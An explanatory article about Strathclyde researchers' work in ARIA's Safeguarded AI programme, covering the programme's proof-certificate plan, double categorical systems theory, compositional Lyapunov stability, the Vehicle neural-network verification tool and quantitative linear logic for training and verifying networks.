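# Strathclyde researchers in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

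## The programme and Strathclyde's part in it

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research. ARIA launched it in 2024 under programme director David "davidad" Dalrymple. It aimed to find out whether engineers could obtain mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do when it runs something important, such as an electricity grid. Researchers from the Mathematically Structured Programming (MSP) group at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow joined the programme's theory strand, Technical Area 1.1 (TA1.1), in September 2024. The group works on category theory, type theory and programming languages.

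### The 2024 plan

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis that set out the programme, began by criticising how developers test AI models. An evaluation runs a finite set of prompts and counts the unsafe answers. Finding none is weak evidence that the model is safe, because a user may later try a new prompt or connect the model to other software in a way that nobody tested. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst output they can, has the same limitation and takes a lot of human time. Dalrymple wanted a bound on the probability of harm that would hold across an infinite family of starting conditions, which no list of test prompts can provide.

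Under the plan, people who know the application would first write a world model with help from AI models. A world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which an AI system acts, including what is uncertain about that environment. Human auditors have to be able to read the world model because every later guarantee depends on it.

The same people then write a safety specification, a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable. It is often an upper bound on the probability of harm. In Dalrymple's example, the specification limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

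Next, an AI system proposes a controller, the program that will choose the actions, along with a proof certificate. The certificate is an easily checked mathematical object showing that a system placed in a world model meets its specification. A typical certificate would show that if condition A holds of the system at time t₀, the probability of condition B at time t₁ lies within a stated range.

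In deployment, the gatekeeper system lets an AI's output through only after verifying that the output is safe. It runs the certificate through a proof checker that engineers have proved correct. If verification fails, a backup controller with worse performance but stronger guarantees takes over.

This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, so a powerful and opaque model can do the searching. People do have to trust the world model, however. If it leaves out something that matters, a valid certificate proves something about the model that may not hold in the real world.

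Dalrymple saw this problem and proposed two partial remedies. One was to monitor the running system for data that do not fit the model. The other was to have the modellers describe a class M of probability distributions instead of a single one. The controller would pass only if P(harm) ≤ ε under every distribution in M, where ε is a level of risk that society has agreed to accept. This helps with uncertainty that the modellers know they have, but less with hazards that none of them thought of.

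A specification could also constrain only a neural network's inputs and outputs, without describing the outside world. Dalrymple accepted that this is enough for some useful properties, such as robustness, which means that a small change to the input must not change the output much. It is not enough for physical safety, because injuries happen in the environment and the specification has to refer to them.

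Even the 2024 version of the programme's thesis (version 1.1) allowed methods with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees", provided that they included adversarial training. Such a method approaches the right probability as the computation grows, which is a weaker guarantee than a proven limit on the error after a given amount of computation. The programme has since changed course, and Ammann (2026) wrote a new thesis for it, but Strathclyde's researchers applied under the 2024 plan.

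### What ARIA asked of the theory strand

TA1.1 had to define the language for world models, specifications and certificates. Other strands would build the software and the user interface, train the AI models and try the result on real applications. ARIA started with the theory because, according to its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), "the bulk of our programme thesis" depended on whether that work gained traction.

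The teams had to supply a syntax, meaning the rules for building expressions and storing them as data, and a formal semantics, meaning an exact account of what each expression denotes. ARIA wanted both in one dissertation-length document that would define the languages and serve as the reference for the rest of the programme. It planned to choose one team as lead author during the first year and receive the document in the second. In September 2026 ARIA's *Funded projects* page still described this document as the "intended output".

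ARIA wanted the language to cover differential equations, Markov processes (random processes whose next step depends only on the present state), Petri nets (diagrams of events that consume and produce tokens) and several kinds of probabilistic program. Modellers should be able to join models of different kinds, so that the behaviour of one sets the parameters of another, and to handle a neural network of 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. An edit to one component should require only a correspondingly small edit to the proof certificate. ARIA compared the possible impact to that of Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind SQL databases.

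The call and the resulting projects draw on two branches of mathematics. One is category theory, the study of objects, the maps between them and how those maps compose. It is useful here because it offers a general way to make a method compositional, so that facts about a whole system follow from facts about its parts and how they connect.

Type theory is a formal language for writing a program and a proof about it, which a computer can check together. The Mathematically Structured Programming Group places type theory between a programming language and its logical foundations, and calls it "the ideas factory for programming languages".

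ARIA published the call on 11 April 2024 and closed it on 28 May. It offered up to £3.5 million in total for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the theory strand lists 22 projects. If ARIA spent the full £3.5 million and no more, the average award was about £159,000, compared with £219,000 to £350,000 for 10 to 16 awards, but it may equally have raised the ceiling. Either way, ARIA chose a broad range of projects for a year that the call had described as exploratory. The work was to turn to a single solution in the second year, from September 2025 to September 2026. ARIA estimated a budget of £1.9 million for that year, and existing teams would have to apply again.

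Teams had to publish openly, but they could change problems midway if they first discussed it with the programme director. ARIA did not yet want proposals to build software, apart from early research code and work in proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematics line by line. Each team set its own criteria for success, which ARIA expected to be mostly theoretical, such as proving three named properties of a construction.

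### The group before ARIA

Strathclyde's computer science department set up the Mathematically Structured Programming (MSP) group on 1 July 2008. The university's *Mathematically structured programming* page lists Fredrik Nordvall Forsberg, who works on type theory, constructive mathematics and category theory, as its leader. The group says it aims to understand computation through mathematics and use that understanding to create new programming languages. For most of its history, its grants have had little to do with AI.

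The Mathematically Structured Programming Group's *Grants* page instead lists projects on type theory and verification. In 2009 Conor McBride and Neil Ghani began a project on reusability and dependent types, which are types that can express properties of the data they describe. They also held a grant from 2015 to 2019 on homotopy type theory, an extension of type theory that can serve as a foundation for mathematics. Clemens Kupke led a project on verifying quantitative properties of systems from 2021 to 2025.

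The first AI project on the list, from December 2020, is AISEC ("AI Secure and Explainable by Construction"), which ran for three years. Its investigators included Robert Atkey of the MSP group and Ekaterina Komendantskaya, then at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh (AISEC team page). They kept working together after the grant ended. In a May 2025 seminar at the Topos Institute, *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) presented joint work with Atkey and Komendantskaya. This work is part of the line of research behind Vehicle, a language for stating what a neural network must do.

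This history probably helped with ARIA. The call discouraged joint proposals from several institutions and proposals from groups unlikely to work together about once a week. Atkey and Komendantskaya's proposal spanned three universities, but the two had been collaborating for more than three years when they wrote it.

### Who received what

ARIA lists one TA1.1 project under Strathclyde, "Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML". The table also shows three projects whose teams include people with a Strathclyde connection, but which ARIA lists under other institutions or an independent researcher. The statuses come from ARIA's September 2026 list, except for the Tallinn project's, which comes from the August list on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

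| Project | People | Affiliation in ARIA's list | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Listed under Strathclyde** | | | |
| Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML | Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey (leads), Radu Mardare, Matteo Capucci | Southampton and Heriot-Watt; Strathclyde; Heriot-Watt; independent | Active |
| **Listed elsewhere** | | | |
| Doubly Categorical Systems Logic | Matteo Capucci | Independent | Active |
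| True Categorical Programming for Composable Systems Total | Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs (leads), Andre Videla, Dylan Braithwaite | Glasgow Lab for AI Verification | Closed |
| String Diagrammatic Probabilistic Logic | Pawel Sobocinski (lead), Eigil Rischel | Tallinn University of Technology | Active (August) |

The Quantitative Predicate Logic team set out to connect two kinds of specification. Engineers who train neural networks write requirements about inputs and outputs, while engineers who build cars or aircraft write requirements about what happens on the road or in the air. According to ARIA's summary, the project would provide one logical framework to connect them, because the literature on specifying, verifying and training machine-learning models has become saturated and fragmented. If it worked, the framework would provide a link the 2024 plan needed between a property of a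 network and a property of the world the network acts in.

Strathclyde's part in the project is larger than ARIA's affiliations suggest. Three of the four people on the project are or have been members of the university's Mathematically Structured Programming Group. Atkey is on its academic staff, and its *People* page also lists Capucci as a doctoral student and Mardare, a specialist in quantitative and probabilistic reasoning, as a former member. Capucci gives his affiliations as both Strathclyde and independent researcher in two papers of May 2026, *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) and *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026). *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* also gives the grant code, MSAI-PR01-P05, and states that the grant funds Capucci, Atkey and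 Komendantskaya.

Neither ARIA's list nor the record kept by Strathclyde's Mathematically Structured Programming Group gives the size of the award. The group lists the grant as running from 12 September 2024 to 31 August 2025, which matches the first year of the call, but still files it under current grants. ARIA called the project active a year after that end date, and the 2026 paper describes its authors' funding in the present tense. An extension or a second-year award would explain this, but the group's page still gives the August 2025 end date.

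People on the other three projects have ties to Strathclyde, but the awards do not. Capucci is working alone on his second project, and ARIA lists him as independent. The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification team includes Master, a former member of the MSP group, and Videla and Braithwaite, whom the group's page lists as doctoral students. The page does not list Mihejevs, who is also on the team. Rischel wrote his doctoral thesis, "Markov Fibrations", at Strathclyde under Mardare and Ghani and defended it in November 2025, so he was still a doctoral candidate there when ARIA listed him on the Tallinn team. Jules Hedges, who supervises Braithwaite and has since left the staff, is not on any TA1.1 team. The group's grant page lists no other award from ARIA.

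Ties like these are common across TA1.1, which drew on a small field. Rischel's external examiner was Ohad Kammar of Edinburgh, who led a TA1.1 project. Owen Lynch, who belongs to two TA1.1 teams, spent a week with the Strathclyde group in February 2026, according to the Mathematically Structured Programming Group's *Recent MSP publications* page. Counting everyone with a Strathclyde connection as part of the university's effort would make its share of the programme look much bigger than the one award it has.

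In August 2026 ARIA listed 15 of the 22 projects as active and 7 as closed, without explaining either term. Teams had to apply again for second-year funding, so a closed project may have been turned down, not reapplied, or simply finished. ARIA also planned to survey the funded researchers twice a year, asking them to rate one another's collaboration and report whose results they were using. This would have measured the projects' worth more directly, but ARIA made the survey confidential. The public record therefore shows who received money and what they undertook to attempt, but judging whether they succeeded requires examining their theorems and experiments.

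## Category theory and type theory for world models

Suppose a neural network controls when a large battery charges from an electricity grid and when it discharges. A model of this system must include switches that are either on or off, a charge level that changes continuously, demand that varies at random, and the network itself. Engineers already have a language for each of these. They would describe the charge with a differential equation, the demand with a Markov process, and the switches with an automaton, a machine that jumps between a fixed list of states. The TA1.1 teams had to find a way to combine such descriptions and prove things about the result.

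### Why category theory

ARIA wanted a common language in which experts could define whatever modelling language suits their problem and then combine it with others. In its 2026 thesis, it rejected extending one existing language because any single language would limit which applications the programme could reach. Models could have infinitely many states, or even infinitely many dimensions. The space of states only had to be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover it.

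The bet on category theory rests on the fact that these languages are all kinds of diagram. Petri nets, electronic circuits and hybrid automata (which jump between modes and change continuously within each one) all consist of objects related by fixed rules. Category theory studies such structures in general, so a mathematician can prove a fact about joining diagrams once and reuse it for each language. The mathematician John Baez, whose work on composing systems contributed to the programme, chose not to join it. He argues in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) that software based on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify.

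Treating every model as a diagram helps less with physics than with Petri nets. The Topos Institute, a research organisation that works on applied category theory, makes a modelling tool called CatColab, which originally treated every model as a category. In *Set-theoretic models of double theories*, a design note for the tool, Patterson (2026) concedes that many quantitative models, including systems of differential equations, "cannot be usefully seen as categories", and proposes letting models be plain sets with structure. This leaves most of the bet intact, because category theory can still describe how to connect two differential equations even when neither is a category.

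In a comment under Baez's post, Capucci called the work "next-gen control theory" and said that much of it combines existing methods. He wrote that "the innovative part is mostly in doing all of it at once."

### Two kinds of uncertainty

ARIA wanted the common language to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. A Bayesian modeller gives each possible outcome a probability and revises it as data arrive. This is reasonable for cloud cover over a solar farm, because there are years of weather records. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, arises when the modeller cannot defend any particular probability. For example, nobody has records of how often a new type of cable fails in its tenth year. The modeller can then give a range of probabilities, or more generally a set of probability distributions.

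The choice can determine whether a system is approved. Suppose engineers know that a failed cable causes a blackout one time in ten, but can only place the cable's yearly chance of failure between 0.1% and 0.5%. The yearly chance of a blackout from this cause is then between 0.01% and 0.05%. If the safety specification allows up to 0.04%, a modeller who uses the midpoint failure rate, 0.3%, calculates a blackout risk of 0.03% and approves the system. A modeller who keeps the range has to reject it, because the risk could be as high as 0.05%. The 2024 plan applied the same test.

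Using ranges everywhere would also be a mistake, because they tend to widen as components are added, and the final bound may be too loose to justify approving anything. So it makes sense to use a single distribution where the data support one and a set of distributions where they do not. Sam Staton's team at Oxford, also funded by ARIA under TA1.1, worked on imprecise probability, the branch of mathematics that deals with such bounds.

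### Double categorical systems theory

The programme's main candidate for a common framework was double categorical systems theory. Libkind and Myers (2025) set out a version of it at length in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*. In their account, a system interacts with the rest of the world only through its interface, such as its inputs and outputs. A double category has two kinds of arrow between objects, and here the objects are interfaces.

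One kind of arrow connects systems. It might wire the battery's charge meter to the controller's input. The other kind compares systems, for example by mapping a detailed battery model with thousands of cells onto a simple one with a single charge level. Libkind and Myers also count a system's trajectories, its steady states and the Lyapunov functions discussed below as maps of this second kind.

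The two kinds of arrow have to be compatible. For example, one engineer might simplify the battery model while another simplifies the grid model. If their simplifications agree about what happens at the plug, the theory yields a simplification of the battery and grid together. If one measures power every second and the other keeps only hourly averages, they don't agree, and the theory yields no combined simplification. A square in the double category represents each case of agreement. Squares fit together side by side and end to end, so engineers can build large comparisons from small ones.

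Earlier categorical theories usually lacked either composition or maps between systems, and some described composition well but had no maps. Baez and colleagues added maps, but only between systems with identical interfaces, which excludes trajectories and any simplification that changes what is visible from outside the system. Kenny Courser's thesis allowed the interfaces to differ, but Libkind and Myers object that its approach obscures the pattern of connections and requires every interface to divide neatly into inputs and outputs.

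Their own framework covers three styles of connection. Differential equations and Markov decision processes connect by feeding one model's outputs into another's inputs, Petri nets join at shared parts, and some physical models share variables. All three styles have the same abstract structure, but the framework does not yet let modellers connect any model directly to any other. To connect a Petri net to a differential equation, for example, a modeller would first have to translate them into a common style.

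Connecting systems can also create behaviour that none of the parts has. If two railway networks are joined, a train can leave the first, cross the second and re-enter the first at a station it could not reach before. Capucci (2025) classified these effects in a talk at the Topos Institute, *Representable Behaviour in Double Categorical Systems Theory*. The whole may have new behaviours, as with the trains, or behaviours that were distinct in the parts may coincide in the whole. New behaviours are the bigger worry for safety, since a list of everything the parts can do will not include them.

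Capucci's own TA1.1 project, "Doubly Categorical Systems Logic", was about the statements people make about systems. An engineer might use one logic to state that a temperature stays below a limit and another to state that every alarm leads to a shutdown. According to ARIA, the project was to classify such logics and make them work together by studying how statements about a system's behaviour relate to how the system is put together. A safety specification is such a statement, so the 2024 plan needed a logic as well as a theory of systems.

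The theory became one of three parts of the programme's main project, according to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog Azimuth. The post names Capucci among the people due to write a 300-page account of the whole framework by September 2026.

### Combining proofs of stability

The most concrete safety result from this work concerns stability. A system is stable if it returns to rest after a small push. Solving its equations would show this, but they may have no usable solution. In the 1890s the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that stability can be proved without solving them, by finding a function that behaves like energy, in that it is zero at rest, positive everywhere else, and always falling.

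Finding a Lyapunov function for a large system is hard, so it would help to find one for each component and combine them. Capucci and Myers (2026) worked out when this is valid in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which Amir Pnueli introduced in the 1980s, gives each component an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs.

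Capucci and Myers begin with machines that move in steps, where these conditions are either true or false. A component passes if a safe state and an acceptable input always lead to another safe state, and every safe state produces an output that meets the guarantee. The wiring passes if the components' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply every component's assumption. If the components and the wiring all pass, so does the combined system.

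A second rule covers comparisons. If a detailed model maps onto a simple one in a way that respects the dynamics, any certificate for the simple model carries over to the detailed one. Each rule corresponds to one of the two kinds of arrow.

With differential equations the conditions become numerical. Let φ be the energy-like function, φ' its rate of change and a the input. To show that a component is stable near its resting point despite small inputs, it is enough to find functions α and κ with

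α(a) ≥ φ' + κ(φ).

Here α measures the size of the input, and κ is an increasing function that starts at zero and grows without limit. The inequality means that, apart from what the input adds, energy decreases at a rate of at least κ(φ). Capucci and Myers cite existing control theory for this criterion and contribute the algebra for combining components that satisfy it.

Take a component x' = −2x + a with φ = x². Then φ' = 2x(−2x + a) = −4x² + 2xa. Since 2xa is never more than x² + a², it follows that φ' ≤ −3x² + a², or

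a² ≥ φ' + 3φ.

A second component, y' = −2y + b, satisfies the same inequality with y² as its energy. Now connect them in a loop, so that each one's input is the other's state: a = y and b = x. The combined system is x' = −2x + y and y' = −2y + x, and the natural candidate for its energy is V = x² + y². Adding the two inequalities gives

y² + x² ≥ V' + 3V.

The left-hand side is V itself, so V' ≤ −2V. The energy of the pair therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2t), a bound obtained without solving the pair of equations. The bound cannot be improved, because the energy shrinks at exactly this rate along the line x = y.

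The components' energy drained at a rate of 3, and the connection used up 1 of that. Capucci and Myers call the amount a connection uses up its slack, and some drain must remain after the slack is subtracted. A stronger coupling, such as x' = −2x + 3y and y' = −2y + 3x, can break this condition. Each component is still stable by itself, and the same method gives 4.5a² ≥ φ' + 2φ. But the connection now uses up 4.5 and the components' energy drains at a rate of only 2, so the proof fails. It should fail, because along x = y the equation becomes x' = x and the state grows without limit.

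The theorem therefore provides a condition to check at the connection, rather than a guarantee that stable parts make a stable whole. An engineer still has to find each φ. For differential equations, Capucci and Myers work through only the series connection, in which one component feeds the next. Their general rule also covers loops like the one above, provided there is enough slack.

Several things that TA1.1 wanted are still missing. The stability result is about deterministic equations, so it does not bound the probability of harm. The general framework admits partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model for an agent that acts under uncertainty and sees only part of its situation, but Capucci and Myers leave the details for later. They also defer requirements about the order of events, such as an alarm that must eventually lead to a shutdown, and they describe no software.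 ARIA lists the paper as further reading in its 2026 thesis, which seems appropriate because the theory is sound but nobody has yet tried it on a real controller.

### A language for categorical constructions

The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification wanted to use type theory to turn category theory into code, which is necessary if category theory is to be the foundation of a software toolkit. According to ARIA's summary, the lab's project was to create a type theory for writing categorical constructions directly, including several that existing programming languages do not support. The unsupported constructions include the functor, a translation between categories that preserves composition, and the Grothendieck construction, which assembles a family of categories into a single one.

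This would have been useful to the rest of the strand. Capucci and Myers build their theory of Lyapunov certificates with a version of the Grothendieck construction, working by hand over several pages of definitions. A computer could check those pages if they were written in a language that supported the construction. The lab also planned to use its language to develop theorems that the programme depended on.

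It is unclear how much of this the lab finished before ARIA closed the project. ARIA's project list gives aims but no results for any team, so the absence of results for this one is weak evidence either way. Some of the work continued. Renaissance Philanthropy's page on another project, *A Structured Representation of Tactics for Machine-Assisted Theorem Proving*, describes Mihejevs as building a categorical programming language at the lab with ARIA's money. According to Azimuth, Jade Master, the other lead, was to build coloured Petri nets, whose tokens carry data, as an example application for the main programme.

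### Vehicle and the car in the crosswind

Type theory has a more developed use in Vehicle. Atkey, Komendantskaya and their collaborators had published work on Vehicle by 2023, before the ARIA grant. It is meant to connect facts about a neural network, which is a very long list of numbers, to facts about the machine the network controls.

Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, divides the job into three proofs:

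1. The network has some numerical property.
2. This property still means the right thing after conversion from the network's scaled numbers to real quantities such as metres.
3. Any controller with the converted property keeps the whole system safe.

No existing tool is good at all three. Proof assistants such as Agda are suited to reasoning about a whole system, but a neural network is far too big for them. Marabou, a solver designed for neural networks, can prove or disprove the numerical property but cannot express much else. Vehicle lets an engineer write the property once and translates it for both tools.

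In their 2025 seminar, Daggitt and colleagues demonstrated this with a car driving on a straight road in a crosswind. The road extends 3 units either side of its centre. At each time step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. A neural network receives the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

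The proof needs one property of the network. Whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, the output must be within 1.25 of −2x + y. These numbers look arbitrary, but a little algebra explains them. If the network returned exactly −2x + y, the car's old position, its velocity and the existing wind would all cancel out of the formula for its next position. What remains is

next position = −2e₁ + e₀ + r + d,

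where e₁ and e₀ are the current and previous sensor errors, r is the network's deviation from −2x + y, and d is the new change in the wind. In the worst case these add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3, which is exactly the edge of the road. The network's deviation has to be strictly less than 1.25, so the car stays just inside. And a car within 3 units of the centre, with a sensor error of up to 0.25, produces a reading of at most 3.25. The property therefore applies again at the next step, and the argument can repeat for as long as the car drives.

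Marabou checks the property of the network. This network takes inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, so Vehicle converts the range from −3.25 to 3.25 into 0.09375 to 0.90625. It then writes two queries, one for a pair of readings that makes the output too low by 1.25 or more and one for a pair that makes it too high. If Marabou shows that neither pair exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many possible readings.

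Vehicle then exports the property to Agda, where a person has written the rest of the proof by induction over the sequence of gusts and sensor errors. The network itself stays outside Agda. Vehicle stores a hash of the network file, a short string that changes if the file does, and compares it with the current file's hash whenever Agda checks the proof. If somebody retrains the network, the hashes no longer match and Marabou has to run again.

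The chain depends on Marabou being correct. Komendantskaya warns that solvers of this kind have bugs and rounding errors, which an attacker could exploit. Researchers have since made Marabou output a proof certificate, and a team that included Komendantskaya built a certificate checker and proved it correct. In 2025, Vehicle did not yet include anything similar, so its users had to trust the solver. The 2024 plan was meant to remove the need for this kind of trust.

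Daggitt and colleagues listed further gaps. Their solvers accept only linear properties, although the laws of physics are often non-linear. Probabilistic guarantees and the difference between exact arithmetic and computers' rounded arithmetic were still open problems. The team also named double categorical systems theory as a possible future target for Vehicle's exports. That would join the two lines of work that Strathclyde's researchers have taken part in, so that a verified network could become one component of a larger certified system.

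The car's proof covers every sequence of gusts and sensor errors within the stated limits, which no amount of test driving could do. Only measurements on a real road can show whether those limits are right. If the wind can in fact change by 1.5 in one step, the worst case rises to 3.5 and the car may leave the road, although Agda would still accept the proof.

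## A logic for specifying and training neural networks

Marabou can check whether a network has the property that the crosswind proof requires, but if the network lacks it, somebody has to train a better one. Training on data alone rarely produces a network that meets such a requirement, because nothing in the data penalises a violation. The main result of the Strathclyde-led project is quantitative linear logic (QLL), in which the same formula can be used to train a network and then to verify it.

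### Turning a requirement into a loss

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. An optimiser calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A true-or-false requirement gives the optimiser no direction, because a tiny change to a weight almost never turns "false" into "true", so the gradient is zero. A network that misses a limit by 0.001 also gets the same loss as one that misses it by 1,000.

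A differentiable logic replaces the true-or-false verdict with a number that varies smoothly. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits by giving each of the ten digits a score, and the correct digit has to score highest. If the correct digit is 4, with a score of 5, and 9 scores 3, then 3 − 5 = −2 shows that 4 leads 9 by 2. If 9 scored 6 instead, the result would be +1, giving the optimiser a positive value to reduce. The correct digit has to be compared with all nine others, so the logic also needs a numerical version of "and" to combine the results.

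Most requirements cover many inputs at once, such as every image that differs from a given one by at most ε in each pixel. Flinkow and colleagues follow standard practice by adding the logical loss to the ordinary prediction loss and evaluating the logical loss at the worst permitted image that an attack can find. The attack, projected gradient descent, climbs the gradient instead of descending it, and returns to the permitted range whenever it steps outside. A badly chosen "and" can therefore make the attack miss violations, and can also make the optimiser fix the wrong thing.

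Several differentiable logics already existed. DL2, which Marc Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives a loss of zero when a requirement holds and a positive loss when it does not. Fuzzy logics are much older and use degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In February 2026 it was still unclear which of the available logics suits training best, according to *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026).

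### Why "and" is difficult

Ideally, "and" would have three properties. It would be idempotent, meaning "A and A" has the same value as "A". It would be associative, meaning brackets make no difference, so an engineer could group a list of requirements in any way and get the same loss. It would also be shadow-lifting, meaning it is differentiable and an improvement in either input always improves the result. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) describes this last property for a robot's task, where the score rises when the robot makes partial progress.

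Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) proved in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* that no operation on the real numbers has all three properties. They were looking for good reward functions for machines that learn tasks written in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating requirements over time.

To see why, suppose an operation had all three properties, and let c be the value of "1 and 2". Then "1 and c" is "1 and (1 and 2)". Moving the brackets gives "(1 and 1) and 2", which is "1 and 2". So c and 2 give the same result when combined with 1. Since the operation responds to every change in its second input, c must be 2. The same reasoning applied to "(1 and 2) and 2" shows that c must be 1, which is a contradiction.

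Familiar operations each lack one of the properties. The maximum of two numbers ignores the smaller one. Averaging is not associative. Averaging 0 and 4, and then averaging the result with 8, gives 5, but averaging 0 with the average of 4 and 8 gives 3. Addition is not idempotent, because 3 + 3 is 6. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity. QLL gives up idempotence, but lets the user control how large the error is.

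### How QLL works

In QLL, lower values are truer, to match optimisers, which minimise a loss. Values run from −∞ (completely true) to +∞ (completely false), with the boundary between true and false at 0. Negation changes the sign. If A has value a and B has value b, "A implies B" has value b − a, which is 0 or less when B is at least as true as A.

The design follows linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Linear logic treats premises as resources that a proof uses up, so it has one "and" for independent claims and another for claims that draw on the same resources. QLL's "and" for independent claims is addition. This suits machine learning, where the prediction loss is often the negative logarithm of a probability. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their negative logarithms add.

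Specifications mostly need the other kind of "and", along with a matching "or". The obvious choices are the maximum and the minimum, but neither is shadow-lifting. QLL replaces them with smooth approximations:

soft "or" = −(1/p) log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

soft "and" = (1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

The table shows what happens to two mildly violated requirements, a = 1 and b = 2, as the hardness parameter p increases.

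| Hardness p | Soft "and" | Share of the "and" gradient (a, b) | Soft "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.313 | 0.269, 0.731 | 0.687 |
| 2 | 2.063 | 0.119, 0.881 | 0.937 |
| 10 | 2.000005 | 0.00005, 0.99995 | 0.999995 |
| Infinite | 2 | 0, 1 | 1 |

At *p* = 1, most of the gradient goes towards reducing *b*, the worse violation, but about a quarter still goes towards reducing *a*. With the ordinary maximum, *a* contributes nothing to the gradient until *b* has fallen to the same level. At *p* = 10, the soft value is almost exactly the maximum, but *a* has nearly disappeared from the gradient. A larger *p* therefore matches the specification more closely but can leave parts of it with little useful training signal.

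Idempotence fails because "A and A" exceeds "A" by (1/p) log 2, which is 0.693 at p = 1 and 0.069 at p = 10. Near the boundary, this difference can change the result. If two requirements both have the value −0.5, they both hold, yet at p = 1 their soft "and" is +0.193, which looks like a violation. This error is on the safe side, but the soft "or" errs the other way, since two violated requirements at +0.5 combine to −0.193, which looks acceptable. Flinkow and colleagues therefore set p to infinity for the final yes-or-no reading, and prove that a formula then holds exactly when its value is 0 or less.

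### Proofs with grades

Capucci and colleagues gave QLL a proof system in which every proof has a grade between 0 and infinity, with higher grades being better. A statement's provability is the best grade that any of its proofs achieves. Graded proofs are unusual even among logics of real numbers. *Propositional Logics for the Lawvere Quantale* (Bacci, Mardare and colleagues, 2023) develops systems in which a formula can have any value from 0 to infinity, but the judgement that one formula follows from others either holds or fails. In QLL that judgement also has a degree.

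Capucci and colleagues suggest reading a grade as an exchange rate. If a pizza costs €5, the step from one euro to a pizza has a grade of 1/5. Chaining steps multiplies their grades, so if a pizza can be swapped for two sodas, the step from one euro to a soda has a grade of 2/5.

The loss of idempotence lowers the grade of the proof that "A or A" implies "A". The proof has two branches, one for each A, each with a grade of 1. At p = 1 the rule for "or" combines them as 1/(1/1 + 1/1), giving 1/2. At p = 10 the grade is 0.933, and it approaches 1 as p grows. These are the same gaps as before on a different scale, because a loss of L corresponds to a grade of e^(−L), so a loss of 0.693 corresponds to a grade of 1/2.

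One rule of the system allows any statement to be proved with grade 0. Being able to prove everything would make an ordinary logic useless, but it is harmless here because Capucci and colleagues prove that a plain falsehood never gets a grade above 0.

This follows from their cut-elimination theorem. A cut is a proof step that uses a lemma, such as proving B and then using B to prove C. The theorem guarantees that a mechanical procedure can turn any proof into one without cuts whose grade is at least as high. A proof without cuts can contain only pieces of the statement it proves, so a computer can find the best grade by checking finitely many proofs. Logicians expect a result like this from any serious proof system, but earlier differentiable logics from machine learning had no proof system.

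By a convergence theorem, the provability of each statement approaches its provability in the hard version of QLL as p grows. In the hard version, a statement has a provability of at least 1 exactly when it is a theorem of multiplicative additive linear logic, a standard fragment of Girard's linear logic (in a variant that merges two of its constants).

The adequacy theorem is the important result for training. For a given network, input x and label, the network's outputs at x are treated as axioms with grades. The specification's provability from those axioms then equals e^(−L), where L is its loss. A loss of 0 means a degree of satisfaction of 1, a loss of 0.693 means 0.5, and the loss of 2.313 in the example above means about 0.1. DL2's theorem covered only a loss of exactly zero, which training almost never reaches.

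Capucci and colleagues define the degree of satisfaction as e^(−L), so that part of the theorem is true by definition. The substantive result is that the proof system gives the same number. To get it, they had to add a rule, MIX*, whose logical meaning they call the most pressing puzzle. The theorem does not imply that training will succeed, and it applies to one input at a time. A low loss at the worst image an attack has found does not rule out a worse image that the attack missed.

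Capucci and colleagues thank reviewers for POPL 2027, a major conference on programming languages, but do not report that the conference accepted the paper. Janis Bailitis and colleagues, including Komendantskaya, have checked part of the theory by computer. They formalised the logic in the proof assistant Rocq by adapting an existing formalisation of linear logic. Capucci and colleagues report that this includes cut elimination but do not mention a machine-checked proof of adequacy. The formalisation appeared at the Rocqshop, a July 2026 workshop in Lisbon for informal presentations rather than traditional research papers, according to its *1ST CALL FOR CONTRIBUTIONS AND PARTICIPATION*.

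### The missing quantifiers

The adequacy theorem covers only propositional specifications, which combine basic statements with "and", "or", "not" and "implies". A claim about all ten digits can be written as a long "and". But robustness is a claim about every permitted change to a 784-pixel image, and there are infinitely many. The proof system cannot express this "for all", so training uses the attack in its place, outside the logic.

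Capucci (2025) proposed filling the gap with p-means in *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning*, first released in 2024. The p-mean of a set of values is the average of their pth powers, raised to the power 1/p. On a scale where higher values are truer, a positive p gives a soft "there exists" and a negative p gives a soft "for all".

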